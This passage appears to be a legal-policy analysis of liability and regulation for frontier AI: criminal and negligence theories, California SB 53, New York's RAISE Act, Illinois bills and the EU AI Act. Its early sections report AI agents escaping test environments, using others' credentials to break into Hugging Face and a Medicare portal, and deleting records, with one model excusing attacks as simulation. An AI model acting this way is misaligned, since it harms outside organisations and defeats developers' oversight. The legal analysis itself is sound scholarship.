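Prosecutors could begin with what individual employees knew. In the United States a company's criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", according to a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*. Some American courts have let prosecutors combine what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals partly on that basis.

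Under that approach, OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face intrusion that its agents could reach the internet, even if the managers who handled the July repairs did not. But courts have been reluctant to combine different employees' states of mind to establish intent. Knowing that an agent might reach the internet is also very different from intending it to break into someone else's servers.

Under Australian federal law, prosecutors can also prove a company's intention by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that it failed to maintain a culture of compliance. A developer that repeatedly ignored escapes from its test environments might fit that description. But an employee, officer or agent of the company must have carried out the prohibited act. In that statute, an "agent" is someone with authority to act for the company, and a court would have to extend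 that meaning to cover software.

Recklessness looks more promising at first. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) suggests that a company could be reckless if it switched off a powerful model's safeguards and left it some connection to outside networks. It also cites *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him.

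The weakness in this theory is that the American offence requires intentional access, even though recklessness about the damage is enough. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers and misjudged how fast it would spread, whereas OpenAI tried, however poorly, to contain its models. A prosecutor would have a much better case against a developer that saw its agent inside another organisation's network and let it continue. Mishcon de Reya asks whether Britain should create an offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm, which would cover developers who did not intend the access.

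The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets victims sue, usually if they lost at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of investigating the intrusion. But victims have to prove a violation of the Act, including intentional access, and the Act rules out claims for the negligent design of software. A company like Hugging Face may therefore have a better chance of winning a claim under general negligence law.

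### Negligence in testing

In a negligence claim, the victim would argue that a reasonably careful company would have contained the model better. The developers have published much of the evidence.

OpenAI acknowledges that it monitored its models' reasoning elsewhere but not during these tests. It reports that the current version of its monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the test logs in real time would have helped to reveal its problem sooner. Neither company has admitted negligence, and hindsight makes any precaution look more obvious. OpenAI can also argue that its agents used previously unknown software flaws. Still, a jury could reasonably expect a company to monitor a model it has asked to hack, especially after the warnings in May.

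These reports also illustrate Ramakrishnan's concern that liability discourages developers from investigating dangers. Anthropic found its intrusions by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and the victims it contacted might otherwise never have known about them. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their reasons before reducing any safeguard, because a documented risk assessment can help defend them against a charge of recklessness. But the same document would count against a company that identified a risk and did nothing about it.

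Causation should be easier to prove than in the suicide cases, because logs record what each agent did. The agent's "choice" should not break the causal chain the way a human criminal's might. California's AB 316, a 2026 law, would also prevent OpenAI from using the agent's autonomy as a defence. *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice* (Rutherford, 2026) connects that law to the Hugging Face case.

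Damage is the hardest element to establish. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials and hire specialists, but those are mostly financial losses, for which the duty of care is narrow. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a computer worm that damaged millions of machines, which is an easier case because the machines are physical property. Courts disagree about whether deleted or altered data counts as damaged property, so the company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted may have a better claim than one whose files an agent only copied.

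A developer could argue that others share the blame. Anthropic might point to Irregular, which built the tests, and OpenAI might argue that Hugging Face had left weaknesses in its systems. In most American states, a jury can reduce damages to reflect the victim's carelessness, but the developer would still owe its share.

### Treating an agent like an employee

Under vicarious liability, the victim would not have to prove that the developer was careless. Suppose a security consultant is told to break into a practice server, gets stuck and breaks into another company's network to steal the answer. His employer might well have to pay, even if it had forbidden him to leave the practice server, because he was trying to finish his assigned work. The AI agents behaved in much the same way. Anthropic found that its models kept trying to solve the exercises it had given them, except when some tried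 to end the task.

The analogy is attractive because it puts the cost on the company that benefits from the agent's work, and would give developers a reason to prevent intrusions that a jury might not trace to a particular mistake. But Ramakrishnan rejects it as the main basis for liability. He objects that the doctrine's scope is limited and that it would distort the law. He also argues that judging a model's negligence raises a "baseline problem" and that artificial agents create a "remedial black-hole problem".

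A court can compare the consultant with a reasonably careful consultant, but there is no accepted standard for a reasonably careful model. A human standard may be too low for a system that works much faster, and a standard based on other models may excuse a fault that they all share. The victim could also sue the consultant personally, whereas a model has no money and cannot be a defendant, so nobody is left to pay if the company is insolvent. The comparison with employment also fits poorly when a stranger runs a model whose weights the developer has published.

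A legislature could settle some of these points by making developers responsible for their agents' acts regardless of fault. This would be a form of strict liability, and comparing agents to employees would then add little.

### The malfunction proposal

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the basis of liability but make it easier to prove. He bases this proposal on the malfunction doctrine in product liability. If a new car's brakes suddenly fail in normal driving, many courts let a jury infer a defect even if the driver cannot identify the broken part, because brakes rarely fail that way unless they are defective.

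His proposal for AI, which might also help the shooting victims, applies the same idea to models. If a model acted like a criminal, or clearly fell short of the safety people may legitimately expect, that alone could get the question of the developer's carelessness to a jury. The jury could still decide that the developer had taken reasonable care, whereas under strict or vicarious liability a careful developer might have to pay anyway.

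The Hugging Face intrusion seems a good candidate for the rule. The agents used other people's credentials to enter servers they had no permission to use, and the reasoning of some shows that they recognised the problem. Hugging Face may need the rule less than most victims, since OpenAI has explained much of what went wrong. The rule would help more when a developer publishes nothing and the victim knows only that an agent broke in.

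Anthropic's cases are harder to classify. A human who honestly believed that a break-in was part of a drill would lack the intent that makes hacking a crime. If courts accepted Mythos 5's statements that it was in a simulation, its conduct might not resemble a crime closely enough. But Anthropic reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the targets were real, and the model usually attacked anyway until the evidence was unmistakable. Courts would do better to judge what the model did and the evidence it had, because a developer should not escape liability because its model gave a convenient explanation. Ramakrishnan's alternative test, based on legitimate expectations of safety, would help here.

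A victim who got to a jury could still be unable to recover financial losses, so Ramakrishnan also proposes widening the duty of care to cover economic and emotional injury when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. A victim whose files an agent copied but did not damage would probably need both changes.

### Duties to secure systems and report breaches

Older security laws mostly protect data by putting duties on the organisation that holds it. The FTC can treat unreasonably weak security as an unfair practice, and every US state requires companies to notify people after certain breaches of their personal information. Australian organisations covered by the Privacy Act must notify the regulator and the people affected when a breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm. The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches also applies to the organisation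 that holds the data.

After an agent's intrusion, these duties fall mainly on the victim. Hugging Face had to work out whether it needed to notify its customers and partners. OpenAI would have had similar duties if its agents had exposed its own customers' personal data, but it says the July events did not affect customer data.

The Medicare case exposes a gap in this arrangement. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia for another month. The breach-notification rules did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion, because it did not hold the data. Services Australia could not report an intrusion it did not know about, and it would probably have had no duty to do so anyway if the agent saw no personal information. Proposed powers for the agency would not have helped either, because they would make outside organisations quickly disclose breaches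 of their own systems if government identifiers were involved, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Only newer statutes on frontier models require developers to report some incidents that their own models cause.

### What authorities have done so far

Hugging Face's report to law enforcement has not led to any publicly announced charges. Cohen and colleagues note that in June, before the intrusion, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. The order may lead to more investigations, but a president cannot remove the requirement of intent from a statute.

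Australia has taken more public action. Within days of OpenAI's July disclosure, the country's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, urged organisations to take care with AI agents, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026). Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reports that the government ordered a forensic investigation after the Medicare breach. The government also set up a taskforce and a rapid review by its agencies.

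The European Commission has reportedly questioned OpenAI and Anthropic under the AI Act, and nonprofit groups cited hacking by AI agents in a November lawsuit to halt frontier development, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). None of these steps has yet produced a penalty for an intrusion. Information Age reports that the Medicare breach has strengthened the Australian government's case for the dedicated AI safety law it plans to introduce in 2027.

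## Statutes on catastrophic risk in California, New York, Illinois and the EU

The main American statutes on frontier models are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three cover catastrophic risk. The EU AI Act covers systemic risk from general-purpose models.

When California's legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, no other state regulated catastrophic risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, a year after vetoing a stricter one, SB 1047. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and the state then rewrote it to follow California's law more closely. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026) dates the final version to 27 March 2026. Illinois enacted its own law on 6 July, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

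| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of certain kinds | Same as California | Same as California | Large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society from the most advanced general-purpose models |
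| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Developers of models with "high-impact capabilities", presumed above 10²⁵ operations, and of others the Commission designates |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Same as California, plus filing a disclosure statement | Same as New York, plus an annual independent audit | Evaluate models; assess and mitigate systemic risks; keep models secure; report serious incidents |
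| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
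| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; the Department of Financial Services for filing failures | Attorney general; the state emergency agency for filing failures | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

The operations in the table are the individual calculations a computer performs during training, and 10²⁶ is 100 trillion trillion of them. An earlier version of the Illinois bill, on the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* page, also delays the duty to publish a framework until 2028.

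The state definitions of catastrophic risk are almost identical. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the frontier model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
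- evade the control of its developer or user.

### How the state laws work

The developer writes most of the rules it must follow. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, decides on precautions, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

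The attorney general can seek a penalty if the company publishes nothing, does not follow its framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

A company might commit in its framework not to release a model until its filters block 99 percent of requests for help with nerve agents. If it then releases a model whose filters block only 90 percent, it breaks the law. If it also tells the public that the filters reached 99 percent, it probably breaks the ban on misleading statements too. But a rival whose framework contains no such figure could lawfully release the same model.

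The first company could also lower its own target to 90 percent before the release. SB 53 would require it to publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days, but would not require anyone's approval. Having to explain the change publicly might still discourage a company that cares about its reputation.

The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to US securities law, which requires companies to disclose risks to investors but does not let the government decide which investments are good. The comparison fits all three state laws. The laws also give outsiders information to use elsewhere, including in lawsuits. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that even voluntary safety standards can carry legal force in negligence cases. A person injured by a model could likewise cite a promise that the developer made in its framework and broke, which gives developers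 a reason to promise less.

### Checking whether companies comply

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find violations. The criticism is fair for the published frameworks, since SB 53 assigns no agency to inspect developers' tests. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of models, but the companies write those too.

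SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. SB 53 gives only these employees a new way to sue. They can sue over retaliation, and a court can order the company to pay their lawyers' fees.

According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, Illinois requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year, while California and New York only require them to describe how they use outside evaluators. Under the earlier bill text, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, have access to unredacted documents, and report any material departures from the law's requirements. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the report.

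An auditor could catch the company that promised 99 percent and delivered 90, but would have no clear power to object if the company had promised only 90 in its framework. Kierans and colleagues describe a similar problem in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, when formal compliance procedures let critical safety problems persist. The Illinois bill partly addresses this by having auditors examine a developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over safety. How much that helps will depend on whether auditors are willing to criticise a client that can replace them the next year.

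The penalties are small for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that qualifies as a large frontier developer, though a company could face several. California legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the State Assembly's analysis of SB 53. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill* reports a similar cut in New York, from $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones.

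Frontier developers with less revenue must still report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about new models, but the main penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up that spent heavily on training before earning much would therefore have these duties but not face fines under those clauses.

### The EU duty to assess and mitigate risk

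The AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks it may create in the EU. The Commission could therefore decide that a developer had done too little even if it had fully followed its own framework. The Commission can demand information, conduct its own evaluation of the model, restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market, and impose fines.

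The Act also covers more models. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities at a tenth of the states' computation threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue. Kierans and colleagues list other criteria the Commission can consider, including a model's autonomy, its performance on benchmarks and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

The AI Act also covers a broader range of risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage for a risk to be covered.

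The Act contains little detail on how much mitigation is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is more detailed. Signing is voluntary, and a developer can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. A developer that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance in another way.

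Under the code's safety chapter, the developer first identifies the systemic risks its model could create, which must include weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It then tests the model and estimates how likely and severe each harm would be. It compares the results with criteria for acceptable risk that it set in advance, allowing a margin for error. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards, hold back the model or withdraw it, and then assess the risk again. It must also send the AI Office a report explaining its reasoning and, in most cases, bring in independent outside evaluators.

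Developers still choose their own criteria for acceptable risk under the code, as they do under the state frameworks. Unlike those frameworks, the code gives the AI Office the evidence and lets it challenge the company's judgment. It is less certain whether the office can do so well. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 people there work on AI safety, a small number for an office that has to question several of the world's largest technology companies.

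### An incident just below and just above the threshold

Suppose a man asks a large developer's frontier model how to make a toxic gas, then releases the gas in a Californian railway station. The model gives him expert-level help that he could not have found elsewhere, and this help contributes materially to the attack. Suppose also that there are two versions of the case, in which the gas kills or seriously injures 50 and 51 people respectively.

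SB 53 covers harm to "more than 50 people", so the version with 50 victims falls just short. The developer would probably not have to report the attack to the Office of Emergency Services. It would still have to follow its own framework, which might commit it to investigating the attack or adding safeguards. It also could not mislead the public about the danger the attack revealed.

Because the attack has 51 victims, it is a "critical safety incident". The developer must report it within 15 days of discovering it, giving the date, a short description and the reasons it qualifies. If the incident still poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, perhaps because the man has more gas, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. A developer that misses either deadline risks a penalty of up to $1 million. But SB 53 does not require the developer to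 withdraw the model, warn other users or pay the victims.

The wording leaves some doubt about whether the smaller attack counts as a critical safety incident. The definition includes harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The attorney general could argue that the model had created a risk of thousands of deaths, and that this risk materialised even though the gas happened to hurt only 50 people. The developer would reply that the legislature set a specific number and intended it to apply. The developer's reading seems more natural, but a cautious company would report the attack anyway.

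The threshold also matters less for some other incidents. A developer must report a loss of control over a frontier model, or the theft of its weights, if even one person is injured as a result. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured, provided that the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

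New York and Illinois would treat the two gas attacks as California would, but would allow only 72 hours for a report. In the EU, a single death can make an event a serious incident, so a developer would have to report both attacks if its model had directly or indirectly caused them. The code allows 10 days for a report when someone has died.

The year's break-ins by AI agents would be hard to fit into the state definitions. Nobody is known to have been physically injured, and the known losses were far below $1 billion. California could require a report only if an agent's behaviour met the criteria for deception, and a developer could dispute whether breaking out of a test environment deceived the company or materially increased catastrophic risk. A state could therefore receive no report of an escape like the one at OpenAI and learn about it from the news.

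### What the laws do not require

None of the four laws sets a maximum level of risk, such as a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. New York came closest to a general limit in 2025, when its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act, on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page, does not include that prohibition. The EU requires developers to mitigate risk but leaves them and the Commission to argue about how much mitigation is enough.

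No developer needs a licence either. New York and Illinois prohibit large frontier developers from operating there without a current disclosure statement, and can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file one. But the statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contact details, and the state does not decide whether the company's models are safe.

The laws do not provide compensation for victims. They create no compensation fund, do not require insurance, and direct penalties to public authorities. New York and Illinois expressly rule out a private right of action, and California allows only its attorney general to seek the civil penalty. The AI Act gives injured people no right to damages for a breach of its systemic-risk rules. But the state laws preserve people's rights under other law, so the victims of both gas attacks could still sue for negligence. California's legislature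 acknowledged this dependence on ordinary care in SB 53's opening findings: "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

The state definitions exclude some very large harms. The cyberattack clause applies only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang closely directed a model while it shut down a power grid, and the model stayed under the gang's control, the blackout would probably not count, however many people died. The definitions also exclude risks from information that is already publicly available in much the same form, and they do not count a fall in share prices as property damage.

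The thresholds apply to a single incident, so they also exclude harm that accumulates across many. If a chatbot contributed to 100 suicides in separate conversations, no single incident would reach 51 victims. Election manipulation, mass unemployment and a gradual loss of trust in news are outside the definitions too, unless they lead to a qualifying incident. The EU definition could cover some of these harms, particularly large-scale manipulation, but only if the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

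Some critics would regulate particular uses of AI instead. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules aimed at general-purpose models tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", because the features all uses share, such as computing power, are poor guides to harm. The same model can raise very different problems when it screens job applicants than when it writes children's stories.

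That argument is convincing for discrimination or privacy, where a regulator can look at the employer or app. It is weaker for weapons, because when a terrorist uses a chatbot, there is no deployer for a regulator to supervise. Kierans and colleagues make the opposing case that the most capable models can be dangerous whatever their intended use, even while companies are still developing them. But Wang and colleagues are right that computation is a crude measure. If training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could be trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change the definitions.

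### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its new powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that the Commission did not name the companies. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

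In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the European Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

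Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson told Bloomberg only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. No developer has yet been fined under the systemic-risk rules, and there is no public sign of a penalty under SB 53, which has been in force for almost a year.

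### The dispute over the research exemption

OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to argue that the AI Act did not apply to the tests. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, calls this a structural gap because the models that escaped were still in internal testing when they did the damage.

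*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, argues instead that the Act may cover models a company never releases. Other parts of the Act support this. The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks extends to those that may stem from a model's "development", which would mean little if the duty began only on release. The Act's preamble also suggests that a model used only inside a company can count as being on the market if it is essential to a product or service the company offers, or if its use affects people's rights.

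The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it is a poor fit for the agents' accidental escape onto the real internet.

The exemption covers only what happens before release, so the Commission's case would be strongest for a model already on sale in the EU when the test took place. It would be weakest for a research model that the developer never intended to sell, which is the kind mainly involved in OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face. The Commission could still argue that OpenAI had released other models with systemic risk and had assessed their risks badly. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

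If the companies are right, the AI Act would not apply to some of the most dangerous stages of a model's life. The gap is smaller under the state laws, because they define catastrophic risk to include risks from developing and using a model, and they require large developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use. But these laws would mostly punish a company for breaking its own framework, so they would not necessarily make it contain a research model any better.

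The Act also lets the Commission fine companies that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its formal requests. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have good reason to answer carefully even if they think the tests were exempt. Any fine over the tests themselves would probably reach the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel or change it.

### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress has not passed a comparable law on catastrophic risk, but it has considered blocking state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. In December President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened states with the loss of some broadband funding. IAPP describes the RAISE Act as the first major state AI legislation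 to pass after that order.

Under the doctrine of pre-emption, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with an existing federal statute or with the Constitution. SB 53 remains in force, and the New York and Illinois laws are still due to apply from January 2027.

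Supporters of a single federal law argue that differing state rules impose needless costs. Levi and colleagues at Skadden, a law firm that advises companies, describe an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. After one incident, a developer might have to report to three state agencies under two deadlines. A small state could also set rules for the whole country, since a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for each state.

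The objection is weaker for these three laws than for state AI law in general. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York and California use the same definition of catastrophic risk and require identical frameworks and transparency reports. A company can largely satisfy all three states with one framework, and the main additional requirement is the Illinois audit. The similarity was partly deliberate, since Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).

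Supporters also argue that states should not wait for a disaster or for Congress. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, the bill's sponsor says safeguards should be in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". The laws require leading developers to do much of what they already did voluntarily, which may explain why Anthropic supported SB 53. For a company that already publishes a framework, the law adds little cost and makes it harder for competitors to save money by doing less. Critics such as Americans for Responsible Innovation see this overlap with existing practice as a weakness, and worry that a federal version of SB 53 would set a low standard for the whole country.

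All three states have prepared for a federal law. California and New York can let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following federal rules that are at least as strict. Illinois similarly lets developers substitute federal rules for its wider requirements, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that those rules would also have to require equivalent independent audits. Congress could still override all three laws without meeting these conditions.

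On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be a demanding standard, though the three state laws contain no express power to block a model. Outside evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic said that it would rewrite the wording on this point, which it called "not precise enough".

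## Who would pay for a catastrophe: the rival Illinois liability bills

The state laws on catastrophic risk do not compensate victims, who would have to sue under tort law. In early 2026 Illinois legislators considered a bill, SB 3444, that would have blocked many of those suits after the largest disasters. OpenAI testified for the bill, while Anthropic opposed it and backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would not have affected victims' claims.

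### The liability shield in SB 3444

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed SB 3444 on 4 February. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), defines a "critical harm" as one that a frontier model causes or materially enables and that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or does at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acts without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

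A developer would not be liable for a critical harm if:

- it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly;
- it had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model; and
- it had published a report at the time of release, summarising its risk assessments and what it did about the risks.

Recklessness broadly means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, so the bill would have excused ordinary carelessness. Suppose an engineer accidentally switches off a model's filter for questions about biological weapons a month after its release, and a terrorist then uses the model to kill 200 people. A jury might well find the developer negligent. Under SB 3444, the families would probably get nothing from the developer, because nobody ignored a known danger and the developer only had to follow its protocol "prior to the release". If the same mistake had led to 99 deaths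 and no other injuries, the bill would not have protected the developer and every family could have sued, so the developer could have owed less for the larger attack.

The protocol had to describe the developer's tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and security, but the bill set no minimum standard for any of them. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's code of practice or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. Developers needed no new documents for a model they did not expect to differ materially from one they had already evaluated. The whole Act would have lapsed once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

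### How SB 3261 differed

SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, resembled California's SB 53 but was stricter.

| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of disaster | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
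| Safety documents | A condition of the shield | Compulsory for large developers |
| Limit on risk | None | No use or release of a model that poses an unreasonable catastrophic risk |
| Outside checks | None required | Annual independent audit |
| Penalties | None specified | Up to $1 million per violation for large frontier developers |
| Victims' claims against a careless developer | Blocked if the developer met the conditions | Unchanged |

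SB 3261 also covered the risk that chatbots would lead children to harm themselves or suffer severe distress. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reported that developers would be liable for such harm. But the bill only allowed the attorney general to seek penalties, of up to $50,000 per violation for large chatbot providers. It gave the children and their families no new right to damages. Neither bill would have created a fund for victims or required developers to carry insurance.

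### The companies' reasons

OpenAI argued mainly for consistency. Its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, told Illinois senators that a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" could cause friction without improving safety, according to PPC Land (2026). The bill's alternative routes to compliance fit that argument. In August 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs had asked California's governor for something similar in a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). A spokesperson also said SB 3444's approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology.

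These are reasons for common safety standards, which a state could adopt without removing liability. The better argument for a shield is that fear of ruinous lawsuits can keep a useful product off the market. Ramakrishnan cites research that found that protecting vaccine manufacturers from liability revived investment in vaccines. But the United States pays people injured by vaccines from a fund financed by a tax on each dose, and they don't have to prove that anyone was careless. SB 3444 removed the right to sue without creating another way to compensate victims.

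Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said transparency laws should not give companies "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The legal scholars Munis interviewed agreed. Anat Lior said companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable regardless of their state of mind, but SB 3444 would have made victims prove intent or recklessness. Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability for AI developers, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

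Public opinion also seemed to be against the shield. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project says 90 percent of the people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability (Wired, excerpted in Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). The group supported SB 3261, and the question as he described it did not mention the safety documents that companies would have to publish in return for the exemption, but opposition on that scale would still have worried a legislator.

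### What became of the two bills

The liability shield lost its supporters within weeks. In April Cunningham wrote that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include "sweeping liability relief", according to Politico reporting cited by PPC Land. In May Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had been silent on that provision and had testified for the bill because it supported a coordinated approach to safety. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, which published her statement, notes that the sponsor had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". The shield was the bill's central provision, so it is hard to see the company's earlier silence on it as neutral.

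The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee on 22 May without a recorded vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page. In mid-May, FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026) listed SB 3261 as still in the Senate, also with no recorded votes. By then its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, was advancing much of it through SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed and which later became law. Amendments clarified that SB 315 created no civil liability, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*.

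In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would also give developers a safe harbour if they published specified documents about their models, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*.

### California's SB 1047

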